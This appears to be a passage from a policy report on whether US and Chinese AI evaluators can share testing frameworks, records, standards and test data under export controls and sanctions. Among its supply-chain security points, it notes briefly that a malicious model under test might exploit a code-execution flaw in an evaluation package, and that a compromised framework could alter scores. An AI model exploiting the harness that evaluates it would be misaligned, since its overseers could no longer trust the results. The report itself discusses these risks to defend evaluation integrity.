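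If the teams must use different judges, human marks can bring their scores closer together. The international network mentions prediction-powered inference, which in its simplest form corrects the judge's score by its average error on a sample:

corrected score = judge's score on all replies + (human score − judge's score) on the sample

Suppose a judge accepts 74 per cent of 1,000 replies. People then mark 100 of those replies and accept 69, while the judge accepted 75 of the same 100. The corrected score is 74 + (69 − 75) = 68 per cent. If the judge and the people disagreed on 10 of the 100 replies, the correction has a standard error of about 3 points, so comparing close scores requires a larger sample. The method also assumes that American and Chinese markers would agree with each other.

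### Agent environments

Rerunning an agent task also requires the computer environment in which the agent worked. Every Eval Ever can record an agent's tools, limits and sandbox settings, but not the software inside the sandbox. Batzner and colleagues describe their work as a complement to projects that standardize how agents run, and cite Harbor as one of them.

Harbor, an open-source framework that grew out of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, packages each task as a folder with the instructions, a recipe for building the container and a test of the result. For the mean.py task, the folder would contain the request to repair the function, the faulty file with its Python environment, and a script that checks the function's average of 2, 4 and 6. Another framework can read such a folder more easily than a task written as an Inspect program.

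Because a recipe can produce different containers at different times, the first team should also send the finished container and its digest.

OpenCompass is a poor framework to port an agent task to because it still lacked general multi-turn support in May 2026. EvalScope is a better candidate. In June it added SWE-bench Multilingual and support for two open-source agents, OpenCode and OpenHands, according to its release notes on PyPI, the public index of Python software. In August its developers improved how its reports link each tool call to its result.

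This layer has less official guidance. The international network's document excludes agent tests and refers readers to other work, including a protocol from METR.

### Questions that one side cannot see

Some test data will never be shared freely. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends sharing by default, except for dangerous content, methods for defeating safeguards, and part of each test set. Evaluators would instead explain how they made and checked the questions, perhaps with artificial examples.

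ISED would let evaluators give sensitive details to trusted bodies and names the members of the international network as examples. Chinese institutes are outside the network, so they would need a separate arrangement or receive only the public version.

Another solution is to share the model instead of the questions. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme in which developers volunteer their models for testing on data that it keeps hidden (NIST, 2026). American and Chinese institutes could each test the other country's models on secret questions and publish the scores. This works best for downloadable models, because a Chinese institute that tested a closed American model online would have to send its secret questions to the company's servers.

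### The same test in two languages

Evaluators also need to match questions across languages. Every Eval Ever identifies each question by a code calculated from its text and correct answer. A Chinese translation therefore gets a different code, and the record links it to the English original only if the translator keeps the original's number.

Matched questions are not necessarily equally hard in both languages. Evaluators could estimate each question's difficulty separately in English and Chinese with item response theory, the method CAISI uses to combine scores. Suppose ten questions each have a difficulty of 0 in English, but in Chinese nine have a difficulty of 0.3 and the tenth has a difficulty of 2. A model with an ability of 1 would have a 73 per cent chance of answering each question correctly in English. In Chinese, its chance would be 67 per cent on each of the nine and 27 per cent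 on the tenth. The tenth question probably contains a translation mistake or depends on local knowledge.

The smaller shift on the other nine is harder to explain. The translation may be slightly awkward throughout, or the models may be weaker in Chinese. Bilingual experts would have to read the questions to find out.

### Formal standards and who writes them

NIST has drafted guidance on several of these layers. CAISI took comments until March 2026 on its draft benchmark guide, NIST AI 800-2. In August, NIST (2026) published another draft on evaluation, AI 200-2. It is also preparing "zero drafts", early texts for formal standards bodies to start from, and intends the one on testing to fit with present and future ISO/IEC standards. In a companion text, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025), NIST asked readers how to add information about testing to the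 documentation for datasets and models.

American drafts already influence the international network. According to NIST (2026), the preliminary consensus from a December 2025 meeting in San Diego reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including its draft guide. The network's July document builds on that draft. A Chinese evaluator can follow that document, but China had no part in writing it, the arrangement Cai Cuihong warned against.

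China has a more equal position on the joint AI committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. China and the United States are both voting members, though the American standards institute runs the secretariat. The Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and Inspur were also among the founding members in 2020 of MLCommons, an industry group that maintains benchmarks and Croissant, a format for describing datasets. Every Eval Ever borrowed its open design process from Croissant.

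| Project or body | What it could standardize | Chinese participation |
|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards | Records and documentation of results | Open to all, but no Chinese institution among the researchers |
| Harbor | Packages for agent tasks | Open-source, with no national membership |
| International network | Guidance for government and independent evaluators | China is not a member |
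| NIST | American guidance and early drafts of standards | Through public comment |
| ISO/IEC | Terms and procedures for testing AI | China is a voting member |
| MLCommons | Benchmarks and descriptions of datasets | Chinese companies among the founders |

The bodies with the clearest Chinese participation are not writing the format for evaluation results. Even if ISO/IEC agreed on a procedure, someone would still have to write a converter for OpenCompass.

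### Rerunning an Inspect result in OpenCompass

Suppose an American institute uses Inspect to test a downloadable Chinese model on 200 short-answer science questions. It runs each question four times at a temperature of 0.6 and uses a closed American model to grade the 800 replies. 568 are graded as correct, for a score of 71 per cent. A Chinese team wants to repeat the test.

The easiest way to repeat a test would be to run the same task in Inspect, which Shanghai AI Laboratory already uses. Rerunning it in OpenCompass takes more work, but it can reveal mistakes in the original scoring code that a second run of the same code would repeat.

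The team could start by converting the Inspect log with Every Eval Ever. No tool then turns the record into an OpenCompass task, so the team has to write the settings itself:

| Part of the Inspect result | In the Every Eval Ever record | What the Chinese team does |
|---|---|---|
| **Carries over** | | |
| Questions and correct answers | Included with the individual answers | Loads them as a new dataset |
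| Temperature and length limit | Included if the log contains them | Copies them |
| Name of the tested model | Included | Downloads the model |
| Replies and marks | Included | Uses them to check its own marking |
| **Lost or incomplete** | | |
| General instruction before each question | May be missing | Looks for it in the original log |
| Code for the prompt and scoring | Names and settings, but not the code | Asks for the code and rewrites it |
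| Exact version of the task's code | No standard field | Asks the American institute |
| Exact files and numerical precision of the model | No standard fields | Asks for a checksum and the precision |
| **Cannot be matched** | | |
| Closed American judge | Name and instructions, if logged | Chooses another judge and measures the difference |
| Chance and small differences between machines | Not applicable | Repeats the run and allows a margin |

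The converter may drop the general instruction because it builds each question's text from the user's messages, while Inspect stores that instruction in a separate "system" message. The converted record may still include the instruction among its settings, but the original log is a safer place to look.

The team should put the American replies into OpenCompass's format and mark them with the new judge before it runs the model itself. Suppose the judge accepts 552 of the 800 replies, or 69 per cent. The team then runs the model, and the same judge accepts 536 of the new replies, or 67 per cent.

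The change of judge accounts for 2 of the 4 points between 71 and 67 per cent. The other 2 could come from the prompt, the software or chance. With 800 independent replies to fixed questions, the standard error from chance is at most √(0.25 / 800), or 1.8 points, for one run and 2.5 points for the difference between two runs, so the remaining gap is not evidence of a fault.

To check the Chinese team's rerun, the Americans would need the saved replies, the individual marks and the settings as well as the final table. The quick-start example for *OpenCompass* produces such a table, a summary in CSV format.

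### The minimum set of files

For a text benchmark, six files would be enough. An agent task needs a seventh.

| File | Necessary contents |
|---|---|
| Questions | Every question behind the published score, with its correct answer, any options and a permanent number |
| Task code | The code or settings that build the prompt and calculate the score, with the exact version |
| Prompts | The final text for each question, including general instructions, solved examples and chat markers |
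| Run settings | The model's dated version or checksum, its numerical precision, the program or company that ran it, temperature and other sampling settings, reasoning effort, length limits, stop sequences and number of repetitions |
| Marking | The rule for extracting answers, the judge's exact version, instructions and settings, the method of combining repeated runs, and a sample of human marks |
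| Replies | Every reply with its mark, linked to the question's number |
| Environment (agents only) | The finished container and its digest, the scaffold's code, the tools, the network access and the limits |

Every Eval Ever already has fields for the replies, most of the run settings and the judge's name and instructions. The American institute could send the rest as ordinary files, without waiting for an international standard. If the judge is unavailable in China, the Chinese team will need the sample of human marks to measure how its replacement differs from the original.

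## Whether rivals can depend on each other's testing software

An evaluator that reruns a rival's test with the original task code has to run the rival's software on its own machines. An evaluator that adopts the rival's whole framework also relies on the people who update it and the websites that distribute it. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a collaborator could plant a backdoor in shared infrastructure. An evaluator could also lose access to updates, or lose the legal right to work with the other side's developers.

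### Who controls the code

Anyone may propose a change to lm-evaluation-harness, OpenCompass or Inspect, but only the maintainers can add it to the official version. The maintainers are EleutherAI for lm-evaluation-harness, Shanghai AI Laboratory for OpenCompass, and UK AISI and Meridian Labs for Inspect. If they reject a fix from a rival country's researcher, the researcher cannot overrule them.

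All three projects keep their code on GitHub, which shows every change and who made it, so outsiders can review the work. But many users install a packaged release from PyPI, and a package need not match the public code. The attacker behind the XZ Utils backdoor exploited this kind of gap by putting part of the malicious code only in the release files. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that logins took about half a second too long.

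Keeping a copy of the code protects a user against unwelcome changes and loss of access. The copy keeps working, and the user can develop it separately as a "fork", but then has to maintain it without the original maintainers. A fork of Inspect made on 1 October 2026 would have fallen 11 releases behind by the end of the month.

### What the licences guarantee

The Apache licence, which covers OpenCompass, describes its grant of copyright as perpetual and irrevocable. The MIT licence, which covers the other two frameworks, doesn't use those words, but lawyers generally expect copies already released under it to remain free to use. EleutherAI could publish its next version under a closed licence, but it could not realistically recall version 0.4.12.

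Anyone who distributes a changed version of an Apache-licensed file must mark it as changed, which helps a second team see where a fork of OpenCompass differs from the original. Both licences disclaim any warranty, so if a faulty scorer ruins a year of results, the maintainers do not have to fix it or compensate the user.

### US export rules and published code

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main US controls on exported technology. *§ 734.7 Published* (eCFR) excludes from them unclassified software that anyone can obtain and pass on freely, including software posted on a public website. An American can therefore publish an improvement to lm-evaluation-harness without an export licence, even though a Chinese military laboratory might download it.

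Some encryption software must meet extra conditions, but these seldom matter for evaluation frameworks, which mostly use standard encryption from other programs. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* notes that European Union rules similarly exclude software in the public domain.

The exclusion does not cover a private test that an American evaluator sends to a Chinese laboratory. That transfer may need a licence, depending on the test's content and recipient. But the rule treats a dataset or algorithm as published if researchers send it to foreign co-authors and intend to make it public once a journal or conference accepts the work. American and Chinese researchers can therefore exchange drafts of a benchmark they plan to publish, which is much simpler legally than sharing one that will stay secret.

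### What changes when an institution is on a US list

The US Commerce Department added BAAI, which runs the FlagEval platform, to its Entity List in March 2025. Organisations on the list need a licence to receive goods, software or technology covered by the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Federal Register (2025) says BAAI was listed for acquiring American items to support China's military modernization. BAAI said the decision had no factual basis, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. The Wire China (2025) expected the listing to make international work on AI risks harder.

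BAAI can still download all three frameworks because published code is outside the EAR. The Linux Foundation (2019) made the same point when the United States listed Huawei. Although Huawei kept the open-source part of Android, Google's phone software, it lost Google's own apps and app store. A listed laboratory can likewise keep a framework but lose the chips or cloud services it uses to run tests.

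Treasury sanctions are stricter because they cover most dealings with people and companies on the Treasury's list, including services, and have no general exemption for published software. Linux Foundation's *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025) explains what the sanctions probably mean for open-source projects, though the Treasury has issued no clear guidance. The table applies this to a Chinese engineer who finds a fault in an American framework.

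| Action | Employer on the Entity List | Employer on the Treasury's list |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading the published framework | Allowed | Probably allowed, as "informational material" |
| Sending an unrequested fix | Allowed | Probably allowed, unless it directly helps the employer's products |
| Improving the fix with American maintainers | Generally allowed if the work is public | Probably prohibited, as a service |
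| Signing a contributor's licence agreement | Generally allowed | Prohibited |

The American maintainers could accept the sanctioned engineer's fix and improve it themselves, but they could not ask the engineer what had caused the fault. Treasury sanctions also cover any company at least half owned by those on its sanctions list, so checking whether the engineer's employer is on the list is not enough.

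The organisations involved in Chinese AI testing face quite different restrictions:

| Organisation | Role | US restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Maintains OpenCompass | No listing in public reports |
| BAAI | Runs FlagEval | Entity List, March 2025 |
| Z.ai, also called Zhipu | Publishes its own testing toolkit | Entity List, January 2025 |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | Leads OpenI, a site for sharing code and models | Entity List, January 2025 |
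| Alibaba | Runs ModelScope, whose community makes EvalScope | Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, June 2026 |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Helped create C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark | A Pentagon list of universities |

MERICS's *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)* reports the Peng Cheng listing, Frontado's *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions* (2026) reports Alibaba's, and Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, reports the university's. The Pentagon's lists mainly affect military contracts and research funding, so they don't stop an American from using EvalScope.

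These restrictions can change quickly. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies linked to a former Google engineer, including the start-up incubator MiraclePlus, according to the Associated Press report *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026). A separate Commerce Department rule would extend the Entity List's limits to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postpones it until 10 January 2027.

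China has its own list of "unreliable" foreign companies. In April 2025 it added 11 American entities, mostly drone and defence companies, and barred them from trading with or investing in China. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports that Beijing extended its suspension of those measures by two months from 10 November, nearly the same period as the American postponement. Both the suspension and the postponement are part of the wider trade truce, so a dispute unrelated to AI testing could change the rules for evaluators.

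A maintainer can lose influence over a project without losing access to its code. In October 2024 the Linux project removed a number of apparently Russian developers from its list of maintainers, citing compliance requirements. They could still download Linux. Writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, Sanders (2024) argued in *Linux banned Russian contributors* that the removal was defensible but unnecessary. Most people suspected that sanctions were the cause, but Sanders reasoned that those sanctions restricted American services to Russians, whereas the developers were Russians supplying work in the other direction. An evaluation project with no lawyers might be just as cautious about a Chinese maintainer.

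### GitHub, Hugging Face and their Chinese counterparts

OpenCompass is Chinese, but it depends heavily on American services. OpenCompass' *Installation and Environment Setup* tells users to install the framework from PyPI, which an American non-profit runs, or from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. The framework normally downloads a dataset the first time someone uses it, often from Hugging Face, so a Chinese team that lost access might not discover that a dataset was missing until the middle of an evaluation.

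To comply with US sanctions, GitHub in 2019 closed private projects and paid services to people in Iran, Syria and Crimea, but left public code open to them. No comparable sanctions cover the whole of China. Most users in mainland China cannot reach Hugging Face because of restrictions on the Chinese side.

Chinese users have alternatives. Gitee hosts code, ModelScope hosts models and datasets, and Tsinghua University runs a copy of PyPI. OpenCompass can load many of its datasets from ModelScope. An American evaluator who relied on these sites would face the opposite political risk. In May 2022, for example, Gitee began hiding public projects until its staff had reviewed them.

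Git, the program that tracks changes on both GitHub and Gitee, identifies each version by a hash calculated from its contents and history. Two teams using different sites can therefore confirm that they have the same version of a framework. If one site closes, they still have the code, but they may lose the bug reports and discussions that explain it.

### Security flaws in testing software

An evaluation framework is an attractive target for attackers. It runs task code written by outsiders and, for programming benchmarks, code written by the model being tested. It often holds access keys to companies' models, and it handles test questions that may be secret. A compromised framework could leak the keys or questions, or quietly change the scores.

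Researchers have found serious flaws in several testing packages:

- **promptflow-evals**, from Microsoft. Aikido's *promptflow-evals is vulnerable to Remote Code Execution (RCE)* (2025) reports that versions 0.3.0 to 0.3.4 could run an attacker's code while reading a request to use a tool. Tested models write such requests, so a malicious model might have been able to exploit the flaw. Microsoft fixed it in version 0.3.5.
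- **Lighteval**, from Hugging Face. This package inherited a flaw from NLTK, a common library for processing text, as Safety's *PyPi: Lighteval* (2024) records. The maintainers fixed it by requiring a newer version of the library.
- **Adversarial Robustness Toolbox**, which tests how well models withstand attacks. Rapid7, a security company, describes a 2026 flaw in one of its evaluation functions, which could treat a user's settings as commands and give an attacker control of the machine.

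All three were programming mistakes, but in December 2022 someone deliberately attacked PyTorch, which many evaluators use to run models locally. The attacker uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the name of a PyTorch component, and for several days people who installed PyTorch's daily test version received it. The package collected files and environment variables, which are settings where programmers often store access keys. The stable version of PyTorch was unaffected, and no public evidence connects the attack with a government.

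Old components are a less obvious problem. For LiveCodeBench and two other programming benchmarks, OpenCompass needs a package that doesn't work with Python 3.11 or later, so its instructions specify Python 3.10. Python's developers planned to stop issuing security fixes for version 3.10 in October 2026.

### What an evaluator can do about it

An evaluator who doesn't trust the maintainers can review one version of a framework and refuse later updates until someone has checked them. This prevents a malicious update from spreading automatically, but it delays repairs. For example, a laboratory that had frozen promptflow-evals at version 0.3.4 would have kept that version's flaw. The evaluator therefore has to follow security notices and copy urgent fixes into the frozen version.

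| Defence | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the exact version and checksum of every component | A silent replacement of the software | Faults already present in that version |
| Reproducible builds, in which two teams independently turn the same source into identical files | Hidden differences between the public code and the package | Malicious code in the source itself |
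| Independent review | Faults that the reviewers recognize | Faults that they miss, and changes made later |
| Running without an internet connection | Theft of questions and keys over the network | False scores |

Running offline works best for models that an evaluator can download. Testing a closed model requires a connection to the company that runs it, but the evaluator can block every other connection and use a temporary key with a spending limit. War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, distinguishes between Chinese AI models run on the user's own computer, which keep data in the user's custody, and services hosted in China, which do not. The same distinction applies to testing software, so an American who runs OpenCompass on a disconnected computer takes a much smaller risk than one who uploads private questions to a Chinese testing service.

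An evaluator can detect false scores by marking the saved replies again with a second framework. Short answers take little time to re-mark, so the evaluator can check every one. If people have to do the marking, a sample may be enough. For example, if tampering changed 2 per cent of the marks, a random sample of 150 replies would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰) of including at least one changed mark. The method works poorly for essays, because honest markers disagree on far more than 2 per cent of them.

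A compromised framework could also change the prompts or alter the replies before saving them. An evaluator can catch this by running a separate program between the framework and the model to record the traffic, then comparing that record with the framework's log. The Engineering Playbook from UK AISI includes such a layer for auditing calls to companies' models.

These defences are all imperfect, but they are good enough for most evaluators. The questions in a benchmark such as GPQA Diamond are already public, and other evaluators can check the score. The risk is greater for a classified cyber test, because a single leak could ruin it and few outsiders could check the results.

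### Whether the House report's reasoning reaches testing software

In Congress, distrust of Chinese AI now extends to open models. In November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China, published a report on American companies' use of these models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They compare the models with Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and requiring an "AI bill of materials", a record of the components in an AI product.

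The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) describes an investigation into Chinese models in consumer platforms, business software and systems with access to sensitive information. The investigation did not concern evaluation frameworks. A ban limited to models would still allow an American contractor to use OpenCompass, a Chinese evaluation framework.

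The argument about dependence partly applies to frameworks. The chairmen warn that replacing a model can take months. Replacing a framework also takes work, because evaluators have to rewrite their tasks and check that old scores remain comparable. But UK AISI reports that Apollo Research, a safety-testing organisation, gave up its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, which suggests that switching is manageable, at least for a small specialist team that wants to change. A framework is also rarely built into the product that customers use, so removing it would not interrupt a bank or a power station.

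The chairmen's concern about hidden behaviour applies less well to testing software than to models. They warn that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. A programmer can read a scoring rule in OpenCompass, but nobody can say with confidence what a model will do by reading its billions of numbers. The exception is software that uses a model as a judge to mark answers. Shanghai's OpenCompass team has released CompassJudger, a judge it built from Alibaba's Qwen. An American who used it would be relying on a Chinese open model of the kind that worries the chairmen, but could choose a different judge.

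The chairmen also describe breaches at South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China with a DeepSeek model. That case involves a third party misusing the tool, so it provides little evidence about the danger to people who run Chinese software for its intended purpose. One of the chairmen's recommendations, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, could even increase the use of shared frameworks, because CAISI already uses Inspect for that work.

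### China's policy of self-reliance

Chinese policy also discourages dependence on foreign software. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that China should rely on itself in AI and build its own system of hardware and software. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that a 2022 order, known as Document 79, required state-owned companies to replace foreign software in their computer systems by 2027.

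China's policy of self-reliance is compatible with using foreign open-source code, because Chinese users can copy the code and maintain it themselves, much as Moonshot did with lm-evaluation-harness. The policy still favors keeping a domestic alternative such as OpenCompass.

Beijing also wants foreigners to use Chinese projects. The House Homeland Security Committee cites a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". It also cites researchers at a state academy who wrote about creating lasting dependence on Chinese technology. An American official who read this could easily see OpenCompass as part of the same plan, even though its licence lets users keep a working copy if they stop relying on the project.

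### How far RISC-V and MLPerf are precedents

RISC-V is an open instruction set, a list of the basic commands that a processor understands. Engineers at the University of California, Berkeley, began developing it in 2010, and American and Chinese companies now design chips around it. The organisation that maintains it moved its legal home from Delaware to Switzerland in 2020, after foreign members worried that US trade rules could disrupt their work. Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, hold senior memberships. In 2023, some members of Congress urged the US government to restrict American cooperation with China on RISC-V, but the shared standard remains in use.

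The Swiss address gave Chinese companies a place in an organisation that no single government runs, although American members were still subject to US law. None of the three evaluation frameworks offers Chinese companies such a place.

The comparison with RISC-V is weaker on security. RISC-V is mainly a written specification, and a Chinese company can build a processor from it without running any American code. Its basic instructions also stay fixed for years, so a company that lost contact with the organisation could keep using them. An evaluation framework, however, is a program that users have to run, and it needs changes whenever developers release new kinds of models.

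MLPerf, MLCommons' set of speed tests for AI hardware, is closer in purpose. In March 2023 the Commerce Department put Inspur, a Chinese server maker that helped found MLCommons, on the Entity List. Results from Inspur's server business still appeared in MLPerf's September 2023 round, under a new name, IEI. Companies that submit results, including direct competitors, review one another's submissions before publication. American and Chinese evaluators could use the same procedure for model tests, with each side examining the other's code and logs before either published a score.

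But they would have less reason to agree to it. Hardware companies join MLPerf because a good result helps them sell machines, and disclosing how fast a chip runs does not help anyone build a weapon. Governments that test models for hacking skills often want to keep the questions and results secret.

### Whether a British tool is easier to accept

Unlike RISC-V, Inspect is not managed by a neutral body. Its developer, UK AISI, works with Britain's national security agencies and has tested a Chinese model jointly with CAISI. A Chinese agency would have good reason to examine Inspect's code before trusting it with secret test questions.

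Inspect is British but still subject to some American control. It is hosted on GitHub, an American company, and the American organisation METR contributes to its code. Americans must obey US sanctions wherever a project is based, so those who work on Inspect could be unable to help a sanctioned Chinese laboratory even if British law allowed it.

Still, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAISI have both found Inspect acceptable for some purposes. An American agency would probably find OpenCompass much harder to justify to Congress, and a Chinese ministry would probably prefer Inspect to a framework from CAISI. Britain's role is therefore an advantage, but the licence is a bigger one because it lets either side examine Inspect, keep a copy and continue without the British maintainers.

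That is enough for rivals to safely use one another's frameworks for ordinary benchmarks. To run secret tests, each side would need its own reviewed copy on machines it controls, and would then depend on foreign maintainers only for improvements.
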